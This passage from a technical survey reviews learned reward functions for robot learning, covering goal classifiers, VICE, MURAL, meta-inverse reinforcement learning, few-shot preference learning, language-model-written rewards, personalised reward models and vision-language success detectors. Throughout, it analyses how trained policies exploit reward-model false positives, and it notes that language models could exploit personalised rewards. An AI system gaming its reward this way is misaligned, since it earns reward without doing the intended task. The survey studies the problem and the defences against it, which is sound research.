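Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 1% of failures, which would be excellent for a network that learned the task from five images. A planner uses it to score 200 candidate plans, all of them wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the classifier accepts at least one is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87.$$

Bringing this down to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. A test set of a few hundred images is too small to confirm a rate that low.

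If 2 of the 200 candidate plans would work, a classifier that recognises 90% of successes and rejects 99% of failures accepts on average 1.8 good plans and 1.98 bad ones. More than half of the plans it leaves for the planner would therefore fail.

In practice, the classifier's errors are correlated, because plans for the same table lead to similar images, and a classifier that accepts one bad image will probably accept similar ones. This makes a batch less likely to contain any false positive, but does more harm when it contains one. The cross-entropy method fits its next batch to the highest-scoring plans from the last one, so it concentrates the search around the mistake.

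Reinforcement learning also exploits the classifier's errors, but over a longer period. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 50,000 steps of failure would yield about 500 undeserved rewards before the policy had learned anything, and each would make the policy more likely to return to the state that produced it. A planner at least takes a new photograph after each action, so it can abandon a plan when the real image scores lower than the predicted one. This helps with errors in the video model, but not when the real image is a false positive.

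False negatives do less harm in this respect. The policy seeks out high scores, as Singh and colleagues point out, so it exploits false positives. They add that how much it does so depends strongly on the negative examples, and that a fixed classifier can avoid exploitation only if these examples cover the whole space of observations. This may be why Xie and colleagues report exploitation for the rope but not for navigation. An agent that can only walk and turn sees a limited range of views, and the navigation negatives include walls, corners and the results of random actions. A rope can take far more shapes than 1,000 random examples can cover.

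The problem is not particular to small networks or to FLO, and vision-language models used as rewards also produce false positives.

### What a threshold can and cannot do

FLO's own defence is the threshold, which works well against false positives with lower scores. If most false positives score between 0.5 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 removes them but also rejects some real successes. It has no effect on a failure that scores 0.99. Above the threshold, the reward is the probability itself, so the robot would get more reward for that failure than for a real success that scores 0.95.

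A related limitation is that the validation tasks measure the classifier's errors on images that researchers collected, while a policy in training produces different ones. A threshold that seems safe on ordinary photographs of ropes may not be safe on the strange shapes that appear over thousands of attempts. Raising the threshold further makes rewards rarer, until the robot seldom receives any.

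### Retraining on the policy's own failures

Another remedy is to show the classifier what the policy is doing. Xie and colleagues suggest this as future work and point to VICE, the method from *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. VICE repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to tell the user's success examples from those states.
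3. Update the policy using the new classifier as its reward.

Nobody labels the policy's states. They all count as negatives, including any successes among them, which sounds self-defeating. To see why it can work, let $q_{+}(s)$ be how often state $s$ occurs among the success examples and $q_\pi(s)$ how often the policy visits it. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier outputs

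$$D(s)=\frac{q_{+}(s)}{q_{+}(s)+q_\pi(s)}.$$

A state that the policy exploits has $q_{+}(s)=0$, so its score falls to 0 and the policy has to get reward from other states. If the policy visits successful states exactly as often as they occur among the examples, their score settles at one half. A successful state can therefore keep a score above 0 even when it is labelled a failure, as long as the user's examples keep labelling it a success too.

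Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained on the same successes and on states from a random policy. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs with the every-step reward. The policy in the last column received a reward of 1 whenever it was actually in the goal region.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
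| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so with the fixed classifier it made almost no progress. On the ant and pushing tasks, VICE beat even the true signal. Fu and colleagues attribute this to shaping, meaning that VICE's probabilities rise as the robot approaches the goal, while the true signal is zero until it arrives. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-designed reward based on the object's position.

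VICE usually needs many more images than a few-shot method provides. Singh and colleagues put the number even higher than the 1,000 and 10,000 in this table. A flexible network given only five photographs can memorise them and reject everything else, since no image from the robot's camera will match one exactly. The formula above assumes unlimited examples, so with five, a new success may not score anywhere near one half. Singh and colleagues also say that VICE needs millions of samples, because it learns only from the current policy's behaviour and discards older experience.

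### Asking the user about the highest scores

Singh and colleagues dealt with the shortage of examples by letting the robot ask questions during training. At fixed intervals, it shows the user one image and asks whether the task is complete. Of all the states $s_t$ visited since the last question, it picks

$$k=\arg\max_t\ \log g(s_t),$$

the one that the classifier scores highest. The answer becomes a new training example, whether positive or negative.

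Singh and colleagues found that asking for labels on the most uncertain cases worked poorly here, although this is the usual advice in active learning, where a model chooses its own examples to label. A reward can be inaccurate in some states, but it must not have false positives in the states the policy is moving toward. False positives are always among the high-scoring states, so asking about those states can catch them. It also avoids wasting questions on obvious failures, which are far more common than successes.

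A few dozen answers cover less than 0.1% of the states that a robot visits in training, so Singh and colleagues combined the answers with VICE's automatic negatives. They also changed VICE to reuse past experience. With this method, a real robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape cloth over an object and shelve a book after 1 to 4 hours of practice.

Asking the user questions seems a good match for FLO, whose users have already shown that they can recognise a success. But the meta-training would have to change, because FLO's starting parameters were trained for an inner loop that contains only positives, and not for a gradient step that includes a "no" answer. One way to prepare them would be to put a few high-scoring failures into some of the support sets. Asking questions also requires a person to be available for hours while the robot practises, which reduces the advantage of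 being able to give five photographs and leave.

### MURAL and rewards that allow for uncertainty

Retraining on the policy's states can create the opposite problem. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that starts in one corner of a maze while all its success examples lie in the opposite corner. A classifier trained until it separates the two groups perfectly can draw its boundary anywhere in between. Every state the robot has reached then scores close to zero, so the reward doesn't show it where to go. Stopping the training early or penalising large weights produces a smoother reward, but its slope can lead the robot into a dead end that is near the goal only in a straight line.

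MURAL replaces the ordinary classifier with one that avoids firm conclusions about places it has little data on. The underlying principle is conditional normalised maximum likelihood. To score a state $s$, it asks how easily the data could accommodate each possible answer:

1. Add $s$ to the training data with the label "success", fit a classifier, and record the probability $p_1$ it gives to success at $s$.
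2. Add $s$ with the label "failure" instead, fit another classifier, and record the probability $p_0$ it gives to failure at $s$.
3. Use $r(s)=p_1/(p_1+p_0)$ as the reward.

If $s$ is unlike anything in the data, each classifier can easily fit the label it is given for $s$, so $p_1$ and $p_0$ are both near 1 and the reward is near one half. If $s$ lies among many known failures, the first classifier can't label it a success without misclassifying its neighbours, so $p_1$ and the reward are both small.

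#### The reward for a state seen $n$ times

The reward has an exact formula when the classifier has a separate parameter for each state, so that nothing it learns about one affects another. Suppose $s$ occurs $n$ times among the negatives and $g$ times among the success examples. The best-fitting probability of success is simply the fraction of successes, $g/(n+g)$. Adding one more copy labelled "success" changes it to

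$$p_1=\frac{g+1}{n+g+1}.$$

Adding a copy labelled "failure" instead makes the probability of failure

$$p_0=\frac{n+1}{n+g+1}.$$

The denominators cancel, which leaves

$$r(s)=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_0}=\frac{g+1}{n+g+2}.$$

For a state that never appears among the success examples, $g=0$ and the reward is

$$r(s)=\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

The reward is 0.5 for a new state, 0.1 for one that the robot has visited 8 times, and 0.01 for one that it has visited 98 times. An ordinary classifier of this type would already give 0 after the first visit. The reward therefore works like an exploration bonus, favoring states the robot has seldom visited. It also limits exploitation, because an undeserved reward shrinks every time the robot returns to that state.

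The reward for real successes also falls with repeated visits, but only to a limit. Li and colleagues train on equal numbers of success examples and policy states. If a successful state occurs equally often in both, $n=g$ and the reward is one half.

A neural network shares information between states, so a place near the success examples keeps a higher reward than an equally unfamiliar place elsewhere. The bonus therefore also guides the agent towards the goal. This works only if it is easy to get between states that look similar. Li and colleagues tested the worst case by dividing a maze into a 16×16 grid and shuffling the coordinates, which made similarity meaningless. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, though less effectively than in the original, and VICE did much worse.

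#### What the meta-learning is for

The exact procedure is far too slow because it trains two classifiers from scratch for every state that needs a reward. Li and colleagues measured 15 to 21 seconds per state, so scoring the 1,000 states in one round of reinforcement learning would take four to six hours.

But those thousands of training problems are nearly identical, since each is the same dataset plus one extra labelled point. MURAL treats each as a task and uses MAML to find starting parameters from which a single gradient step approximates the full solution well. A dataset of $n$ points provides $2n$ such tasks, one for each point with each label. Meta-learning cut the time to about 9 milliseconds per state, 1,600 to 2,300 times faster. A full round took 39 to 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 seconds for an ordinary classifier.

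One extra point can easily have too little effect on a network's training, because with 2,048 examples in batches of 32, it would appear in only one batch in 64. MURAL therefore includes it in every batch at a reduced weight and gives more weight to examples near it.

MURAL and FLO both use MAML, but for different purposes. FLO's tasks are different goals, so what it learns carries over to new goals. MURAL's tasks all concern the same goal, so meta-learning saves computing time but transfers nothing to a new goal. MURAL needed 150 success examples for each environment.

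#### Results

Li and colleagues tested MURAL in seven simulated environments: two mazes, three tasks for a Sawyer arm (pushing a puck, opening a door and lifting a ball), an ant in a maze, and a robotic hand moving an object. They report that it outperformed VICE and the other earlier methods tested, over five runs in each environment. It also did as well as or better than a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. VICE with a general novelty bonus still performed worse than MURAL, so the benefit came from more than extra exploration.

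The states the robot visited support this explanation. By the end of training, MURAL had visited about 70% of the possible states, far more than VICE, but it neglected those that led away from the goal. MURAL performed poorly when the success examples were removed from its classifier and the resulting bonus was added to an ordinary classifier's reward. It also performed poorly when it took the single gradient step without meta-training.

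In another maze, the researchers gave success examples for the left side only and hid further rewards on the right. MURAL found the hidden rewards, which were closer, while VICE got stuck near the examples. MURAL's exploration was useful here because the hidden places really were successes, but much of it would have been wasted for a user who wanted only the left-hand goal.

These results seem to conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that VICE's reward provides useful shaping, probably because the tasks differ. Pushing a cylinder or crossing open ground mostly requires steady movement in one direction, which a reward that roughly increases toward the goal is enough to encourage. Several of Li and colleagues' tasks require a detour or an intermediate step, such as grasping the ball before lifting it.

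MURAL's setting also differs from FLO's, although both methods use MAML. MURAL's classifiers take the positions of robots and objects as input, so the tests don't show whether the method can estimate uncertainty from camera images, where a new shadow could make a familiar scene look unvisited. All the experiments were in simulation, where a robot can explore at length without damaging anything.

The two methods also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. FLO's threshold gives no reward to an unfamiliar image with a middling score, while MURAL gives a reward of 0.5 to a state unlike any in its training data. MURAL can safely reward unfamiliar states only because each state the robot visits then becomes a negative example. With a classifier that stays fixed after five photographs, the same reward would send the robot back to the same unfamiliar failures indefinitely.

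## Meta-learned reward functions from demonstrations and comparisons

Success images can't show that the robot should go around a glass on its way to the goal. A user can convey this by demonstrating the task or comparing the robot's attempts, and a meta-learner can also learn to infer a reward from these demonstrations or comparisons. As with success images, the meta-learner has to rely on earlier tasks for whatever the new evidence leaves out.

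### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a demonstration. Many rewards would. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, including the behaviour in the demonstration. The maximum-entropy version deals with this by treating demonstrations as samples from a distribution that favours high rewards:

$$p(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t)\Big),$$

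where $\tau$ is a path through the states $s_t$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With zero reward, all paths of the same length are equally likely, so a demonstrator who walked straight to the goal would have done so by chance. To make the demonstrations more likely, the method changes the reward of each state $s$ in proportion to

$$\mu_{D}(s)-\mu_r(s),$$

where $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the demonstrations visit the state and $\mu_r(s)$ is how often an agent following the current reward would visit it. Suppose the demonstrator takes ten steps on dirt and none on grass, while the agent would take six on dirt and four on grass. The update then raises the reward for dirt and lowers it for grass.

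Unlike a goal classifier, this method can't fit its examples by scoring everything highly, because adding the same amount to every state's reward doesn't change which paths of a given length are likely. The agent's own expected behaviour serves as the negative examples. But each update requires solving a planning problem to compute that behaviour, and a flexible network can still fit a few demonstrations by rewarding the exact paths they took.

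### Meta-learning the starting reward

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner et al., 2019) combined this procedure with MAML. The resulting method, MandRIL, adapts all the parameters of a network that computes rewards from images. For each task, the support and query sets contain different demonstrations. Meta-training needs demonstrations of many related tasks, after which the user supplies one or a few demonstrations of a new task.

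In one test of MandRIL, an agent had to reach a target object on a map while avoiding two others and keeping to its preferred terrain. Xu and colleagues then rearranged the objects, so a reward that had overfit to the demonstrated path would fail. MandRIL did best when there were few demonstrations, even with objects that were not in meta-training. With 20 or more demonstrations, training a new reward from scratch worked just as well.

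The other test took place in simulated houses, with 1,004 meta-training tasks. The agent had to go to an object or place, or carry an object from one place to another. The reward network received images that already labelled each object's class, so it didn't have to learn to recognise a cup. The table gives success rates in percent after five demonstrations:

| Method | Carrying, known houses | Navigation, known houses | Carrying, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
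|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward trained from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| One reward trained on all tasks, then adapted | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

Ordinary pretraining was worse than no pretraining, so the benefit came from training the initial parameters to adapt. The paper also reports overall success rates in known houses of 77.3% for MandRIL and 65.4% for training from scratch, but the 77.3% looks too high. The other methods' totals imply roughly equal numbers of carrying and navigation tasks, and with that mix MandRIL's overall rate would be about 72%.

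MandRIL was trained with one inner step, but its results on new tasks kept improving with up to 20 steps. Each step also lowers the reward for states the agent visits too often, whereas a classifier that adapts to positive examples alone risks becoming too lenient with extra steps. MandRIL's main limitation is that it needs a finite set of states and a known model of how actions change them, neither of which a robot handling cutlery has.

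### The multi-task version and unknown dynamics

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simpler way to share information between tasks. Each task $i$ has its own reward parameters $\theta_i$, and a penalty keeps them close to the average over all tasks, $\bar\theta$:

$$\max_{\theta_i}\ \log p(\tau_i\mid\theta_i)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

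The test used a 9×9 grid where the tasks differed only in the value of gold and silver. The method had 1,000 demonstrations for each of two tasks and a few for the third. Two demonstrations of the third task were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs. Learning that task without data from the other two took at least 50 demonstrations, even in the best run.

This is a large saving, but the tasks shared a map and the method learned a separate value for every cell, so those values would not apply to another map. MandRIL's rewards can transfer to a new house because they depend on what the image shows.

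To handle unknown dynamics, Gleave and Habryka used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy alongside the reward. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the policy's, much as VICE separates success examples from the policy's states, and the reward is part of that classifier. An outer loop based on Reptile learns the reward's starting parameters.

One test of meta-learned rewards used a car in a valley with a flag on each hill. When the correct flag was always on the same side, one demonstration was enough even without meta-learning. When the correct flag was a particular colour and its side varied, the single-task method was unreliable even after 100 demonstrations. The meta-learned version failed too, because the outer loop can't learn a good starting point if the inner loop makes no consistent progress. The learned rewards also tended to work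 only with the policy trained alongside them, and new policies usually failed to learn from them.

Gleave and Habryka suggested meta-learning the policy together with the reward. Wang, Li and Chan (2021), in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, did this for simulated lane changes. They meta-trained on 3,000 demonstrations each of conservative and neutral driving, then adapted to aggressive driving with 5 to 50 demonstrations. They report performance close to the expert's, but they tested generalisation on only one new driving style.

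### Inferring the task from one unlabelled demonstration

Both MandRIL and the grid method need to know which demonstrations belong to the same task. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, removed this requirement. Their method, PEMIRL, learns from an unsorted mixture of demonstrations and has two main parts:

- An encoder $q(m\mid\tau)$ reads a demonstration and infers a hidden variable $m$ that describes the task, such as the position of the goal.
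- A reward function $f(s,a,m)$ scores each state and action given that variable.

For a new task, the user gives one demonstration, and only $m$ changes. No gradient step is needed. Meta-training also needs an environment to run policies in, but not a model of its dynamics.

Training could produce one average reward function for all tasks that ignores $m$, just as a few-shot classifier can ignore its support set. PEMIRL therefore adds the term $E[\log q(m\mid\tau)]$ to the objective, computed on behaviour that the reward produces. This term is high only if the encoder can recover $m$ from that behaviour, so different values of $m$ have to produce different behaviour.

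Yu and colleagues then tested whether the reward captured the goal or just the demonstrated route. After the demonstration, they moved a barrier in a maze to the other side, or disabled two legs of a simulated ant. The table gives average returns, where higher is better:

| | Maze | Maze, barrier moved | Ant | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.2 | −5.4 | 969 | 331 |
| Imitation learning from one demonstration | −6.7 | −28.6 | 219 | −28 |
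| PEMIRL's own policy | −7.4 | −28.9 | 846 | −47 |
| New policy trained with PEMIRL's reward | – | −9.0 | – | 153 |

In the original maze, imitation did slightly better than PEMIRL, so inferring a reward was unnecessary. After the barrier moved, every imitation policy still headed for the old opening, while a new policy trained on the inferred reward found a way around. This is the strongest argument for learning a reward rather than copying actions, but training the new policy took another round of trial and error. The ant also achieved less than half of the expert's return.

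### Judging whether two videos show the same task

A system that learns from videos of humans lets a person demonstrate a task without controlling the robot. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) trained a network called DVD to estimate the probability that two videos show the same task. For a new task, the user supplies one video of a person doing it. DVD's estimate serves as the reward for planning with predicted videos, without any change to the network.

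Training uses pairs of videos with the same task label as positives and pairs with different labels as negatives. The human videos came from a public collection of 220,837 clips of 174 basic actions, and DVD used clips of up to 15 of those actions. In simulation, it also used 120 robot demonstrations of each of three tasks. Because DVD compares whole clips, it can represent goals such as moving two objects apart, where success depends on their starting distance, which a single success image doesn't show.

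On three simulated tasks left out of DVD's training, planning succeeded 33% of the time when DVD had trained only on robot videos. Adding human videos of nine other tasks raised this to 55%. Choosing actions at random succeeded 20% of the time. In a new setting, a real robot using DVD moved a tissue box to the left, another unseen task, in 14 of 20 trials. Training on robot videos alone led to at most 8 successes.

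These were the best results for any number of human tasks. With videos of 12 human tasks, the simulated result fell to 46% and the real one to 9 out of 20. The tasks were also not entirely new to DVD. Its frozen video encoder had already been trained on the entire collection of human clips, so only the part that compares videos had not seen those tasks.

The negatives are also videos of other tasks, not failed attempts at the same one, so training does little to teach DVD the difference between a closed drawer and one that is still open a crack. Chen, Nair and Finn acknowledge that they tested only coarse tasks, not precise ones.

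### Adapting a reward with comparisons

A user who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. If $R(\sigma)$ is the total reward over a short clip $\sigma$, the usual model of such answers is

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)}+e^{R(\sigma_2)}},$$

the probability that the user prefers the first clip. Training raises the total for the preferred clip relative to the other. Learning a reward this way from scratch takes thousands of answers. PEBBLE, an earlier method, used 25,000 to learn to open a drawer.

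*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) used MAML to learn an initial reward model from comparisons on earlier tasks. On six new simulated manipulation tasks, the method generally matched PEBBLE with a twentieth as many comparisons, though that would still be 1,250 comparisons for the drawer task.

Each time new comparisons arrive during training, the method resets the reward function to its meta-learned parameters and adapts it to all the comparisons so far. Continuing from the previous reward function worked less well, perhaps because parameters that have moved away from the meta-learned starting point adapt less easily.

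Meta-training used 10 kinds of task with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million comparisons in total. Software labeled them from known rewards, which took almost no effort. If people had to label them, the 23,750 answers saved on each new task would make up for that work only after about 63 tasks.

With human answers, the method learned simple tasks from around a hundred comparisons or fewer. Four users each gave 48 answers on an arm-reaching task, and the method beat PEBBLE for all four. Its performance fell once fewer than about 75% of the answers agreed with the true reward. The most informative comparisons were often between clips that people couldn't tell apart, so Hejna and Sadigh let users skip questions and chose more of the comparisons at random.

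The robot test was less convincing. Policies trained in simulation moved a real arm to within about 6 cm of its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE, but the paper defines success at this task as coming within 2.5 cm.

### Rewards written by a language model

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, replaced meta-training on robot tasks with the general knowledge of a language model. The user describes the task, and the model also receives the simulator's code. The method then works as follows:

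1. The language model writes six reward functions as computer programs.
2. Reinforcement learning trains one policy with each.
3. The user watches six videos and picks the best and the worst.
4. The language model receives those choices, along with records of how the rewards changed during training, and writes six new programs.

After five rounds, the user chooses the best video overall. Only the program changes, while the language model's parameters stay fixed. If each choice is counted as a series of pairwise comparisons, the user makes 9 per round and 4 at the end, or 49 in all.

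The table gives scores on four simulated tasks, each the best of five runs. The conventional methods learn a reward from comparisons without a language model:

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Shadow Hand | Allegro Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional method, up to 15,000 comparisons | 9.36 | 6.16 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Language model without feedback | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 | 23.88 |
| ICPL with human choices | 11.14 | 8.39 | 10.74 | 24.13 |
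| ICPL with choices based on the true score | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 | 25.03 |

Yu, Tan and colleagues report that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than the conventional methods. Most of that advantage seems to come from the language model, which did as well or better on these tasks without any feedback. This makes sense because the user gives it so little information. Choosing the best and worst of six videos has 30 possible outcomes, or about 5 bits, so the whole procedure provides at most 27 bits.

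The paper reports an average gain of 18.4% from human feedback over five tasks. That average includes a 55% gain on a quadcopter task, where the difference was tiny compared with the variation between runs. The gain was about 1% for the humanoid and the Allegro hand. Feedback may matter more for goals that are hard to describe. When the task was to make a humanoid jump like a person, early programs produced a hop that began by lifting one leg, while later ones used both legs. A clear majority of human judges preferred ICPL's results to those without feedback.

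ICPL has to train 30 policies before the user is finished, so it depends on a fast simulator. Its programs can also use exact positions and speeds from the simulator, which a robot with only a camera would have to estimate.

### Reward models for individual users

Developers of language models also train reward models on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. A single reward model for all users ignores differences in their tastes, but one user rarely provides enough comparisons to train a separate one. In the meta-learning version of this problem, each user is treated as a task.

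Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write the reward for user $u$ as a weighted sum of shared reward functions $\phi_k$:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The inner loop adapts only the weights to a user's comparisons. The outer loop learns the starting weights and the shared functions from many other users, with extra emphasis on those whose choices are hardest to predict. Two shared functions were enough. Since doubling both weights doesn't change which answer wins, this describes a user's choices with essentially one number, the balance between the two functions.

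On PRISM, a dataset with about six conversations per user, the method predicted new users' choices with 65.2% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for a single shared reward. Part of that gain came from a newer underlying model, since accuracy with the older one was 64.9%. Fitting each user's weights without meta-learning gave 63.1%, which is worse than not personalising at all.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) fits each user by weighting a set of shared reward functions. It reports a 10–15% gain in AUC-ROC over a single reward shared by all users, using fewer than ten answers from each new user. AUC-ROC measures how well a model separates preferred responses from rejected ones. *LoRe* (2025) also fits a new user's weights to a handful of comparisons, but it scored below the single shared reward on PRISM when Cai and colleagues tested it. The benefit seems to depend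 heavily on the data and the measure.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers the weights with an encoder in a single pass, much as PEMIRL infers its task variable. Comparisons may be unnecessary if other information about the user is available. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a model that ranked answers using only a user's profile performed about as well as one of the stronger methods that learn from comparisons.

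Cai and colleagues measured only how well the reward predicts choices. They warn that a language model trained to maximise a personalised reward could exploit errors in that reward, and that learning the reward from so little feedback may make this worse.

### Choosing between demonstrations, comparisons and success images

Demonstrations carry the most information about how to act. A single one can convey a preference for dirt over grass. They also tend to take the most effort to collect, especially because meta-training needs demonstrations of many other tasks. Researchers studying meta-learned rewards have largely avoided this effort. Gleave and Habryka generated their demonstrations with a planner, and Yu and colleagues used policies trained on the true reward. People are less consistent than planners or trained policies, so these methods might need more demonstrations from them.

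Comparisons can correct a reward while the robot is learning. If the policy finds a way to exploit the reward, the user can rank that behaviour below a real attempt at the task, and the next update will lower the reward for it. A classifier that is trained on five photographs and then fixed can't be corrected this way. Comparisons also help before the robot has succeeded, because one failure can be better than another. But they don't show when a task is complete. Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, so a robot that must finish with the fork before moving the cup still needs some measure of success.

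Hejna and Sadigh compared their method, which they gave 200 comparisons, with Eysenbach and colleagues' method, which they gave 200 success examples. Their method did better on both tasks, running at a set speed and getting around a barrier. However, only their method had trained on earlier tasks, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from using comparisons instead of examples. Running at a set speed is also hard to specify with success images, since a user can't easily pose a running robot's joints.

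Success images still take the least effort to provide when the user can arrange the outcome by hand. A user who also cares how the outcome is reached could add a few comparisons during training, for example to penalise attempts that scrape the fork across the plate.

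## Vision-language models as few-shot success detectors

A user who wants the fork to the right of the plate can also simply say so. FLO can't use the sentence, because the five photographs are its only information about a new task. A vision-language model (VLM), trained on very large collections of images and text, can often judge such a goal from the words alone. A model used in this way is a success detector,

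$$\hat{y}=f(\ell,\,o_{1:t}),$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $o_{1:t}$ is the video up to step $t$. The instruction takes the place of the support set. Pretraining takes over much of the role of meta-training, because the model has already learned what forks and plates look like and what "to the right of" means. It is less obvious whether examples of the new task still help.

### Success as a question about a video

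In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as a visual question answering problem, which they called SuccessVQA. People watched recorded attempts and marked when each task was complete. The researchers cut the recordings into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames of each, and attached a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The correct answer was "yes" if the clip ended in success and "no" otherwise.

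They then fine-tuned Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on these questions, updating only the layers that process images. Freezing the language layers presumably helped preserve what the model knew about words that never appeared in the robot data.

This took far more labels than FLO did. For a simulated household alone, the training set had 546,887 attempts and 1.4 million clips, while FLO's arrangement data had about 8,540 labels. As in meta-training, the developers collect the labels only once. A new task then needs only a sentence, with no inner-loop adaptation.

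Du and colleagues tested a fine-tuned VLM under two kinds of change from its training. In the household, the model had to judge instructions it had not seen, such as arranging objects in a circle after training on arranging them in a row. On a real robot, the tasks were familiar, but the camera angle changed or extra objects appeared. In both tests, the VLM was more accurate than detectors built specifically for each setting. New videos from cameras people wore in everyday life were still difficult.

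### Comparing an attempt with a demonstration

RoboCLIP (Sontakke et al., 2023) can compute a reward from one video of the task done correctly. A frozen network, trained on narrated videos, turns the demonstration and the robot's attempt into vectors $z_d$ and $z$, and the reward is their scalar product, $z_d\cdot z$. This is much like a prototype classifier with a single example, except that it has no threshold for success.

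Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used RoboCLIP as a baseline in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. They found that RoboCLIP's reward varied by up to three orders of magnitude between successful videos of the same task. Even after they rescaled the reward to lie between 0 and 1, robots trained with it achieved no meaningful success on four tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated tabletop manipulation.

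A scalar product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, which may explain some of the variation. RoboCLIP's similarity score also covers everything in the video, including the arm, a weakness it shares with goal images.

### Putting examples in the prompt

A VLM can also use examples in its prompt. Generative Value Learning (GVL; Ma et al., 2025) puts frames from a demonstration in the prompt, each labeled with the percentage of the task completed. The model then estimates a percentage for each frame of a new attempt, without any change to its parameters. The frames are shuffled, so the model can't do well just by outputting rising numbers.

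GVL works much better with some models than with others. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) measured how well GVL's estimates matched the true order of frames in successful robot videos from 33 datasets. The rank correlation was 0.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.22 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and about zero with Molmo2-8B. These figures reflect how well each model can follow the procedure and don't measure how much the examples contribute.

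Gumbsch and colleagues tested the effect of examples more directly. Their basic detector, also built on Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at five frames of an attempt and answers 0 or 1. When they added a ten-frame demonstration to the prompt and used the answers to train robots on two MetaWorld tasks, the robots did worse on both than with the basic detector. Showing the full video or asking for a written explanation also worsened results. The researchers suspect that longer prompts make the judgement harder for the model.

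Liu and colleagues found the opposite with their system, VLMeg. Its prompt contains three images: the scene before the task, a completed scene and the image to be judged. On a simulated tap, the two reference images raised accuracy from 42% to 100%. The test had only 20 images, 10 successes and 10 failures, and 42% of 20 is not a whole number, so the lower figure is either an average or a mistake. The failures were hard to recognise, though, because the arm was in nearly the same pose as in a successful demonstration but the tap had not moved.

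The same VLM recognized 20% of successes with unusual arm poses, or 2 out of 10, in a test that also used just 20 images. It accepted 2 of the 10 failures as well, so its answers were no better than chance.

VLMeg avoids many such images by being selective about what the VLM sees:

1. A video generator, fine-tuned on three to five demonstrations, produces a video of success that starts from the current scene. Its last frame becomes the reference image.
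2. A separate network compares each frame of the robot's attempt with the later frames of the generated video.
3. If no frame reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt counts as a failure and the system doesn't consult the VLM.
4. Otherwise, the VLM judges the most similar frame.

VLMeg may give no reward to a robot that closes a tap in an unexpected way. It beat five other VLM-based rewards on 12 MetaWorld tasks, but it also rewards the robot at every step for following a generated video, and its results were much weaker without this per-step reward. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the reference images contributed.

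The two studies may disagree because they used different models. VLMeg relied on GPT-5.5, and replacing it with an open 8-billion-parameter model led to much worse policies. Larger models are probably better at comparing several images. But VLMeg also used two still images, while Gumbsch and colleagues used a ten-frame video, and the 42% and 100% are accuracies on selected images, not results from training a robot. Testing each model with and without the same examples would help show whether the models explain the disagreement.

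### Using examples to rewrite the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues had more success when they used demonstrations to improve the wording of the instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs 3 to 10 demonstrations in which every frame has a label for whether the task is complete. It then works as follows:

1. Cut each demonstration of $T$ frames into $T$ clips, each running from the start to a later frame. The short clips are negatives, because the task is not yet complete, and the longest ones are positives.
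2. Have a frozen VLM, the critic, judge every clip using the current instruction $p$.
3. Give a second VLM the instruction, the critic's error rates, a demonstration and five clips that the critic misjudged. This VLM writes a new instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher, and repeat from step 2 for 100 rounds.

The score is

$$\hat{O}(p)=\mathrm{TNR}(p)+0.01\,\mathrm{TPR}(p),$$

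where TNR is the fraction of negative clips that the critic rejects and TPR is the fraction of positive clips that it accepts. One percentage point fewer false positives is worth as much as 100 points more true positives. Gumbsch and colleagues chose this weighting because a robot in training seeks out false positives.

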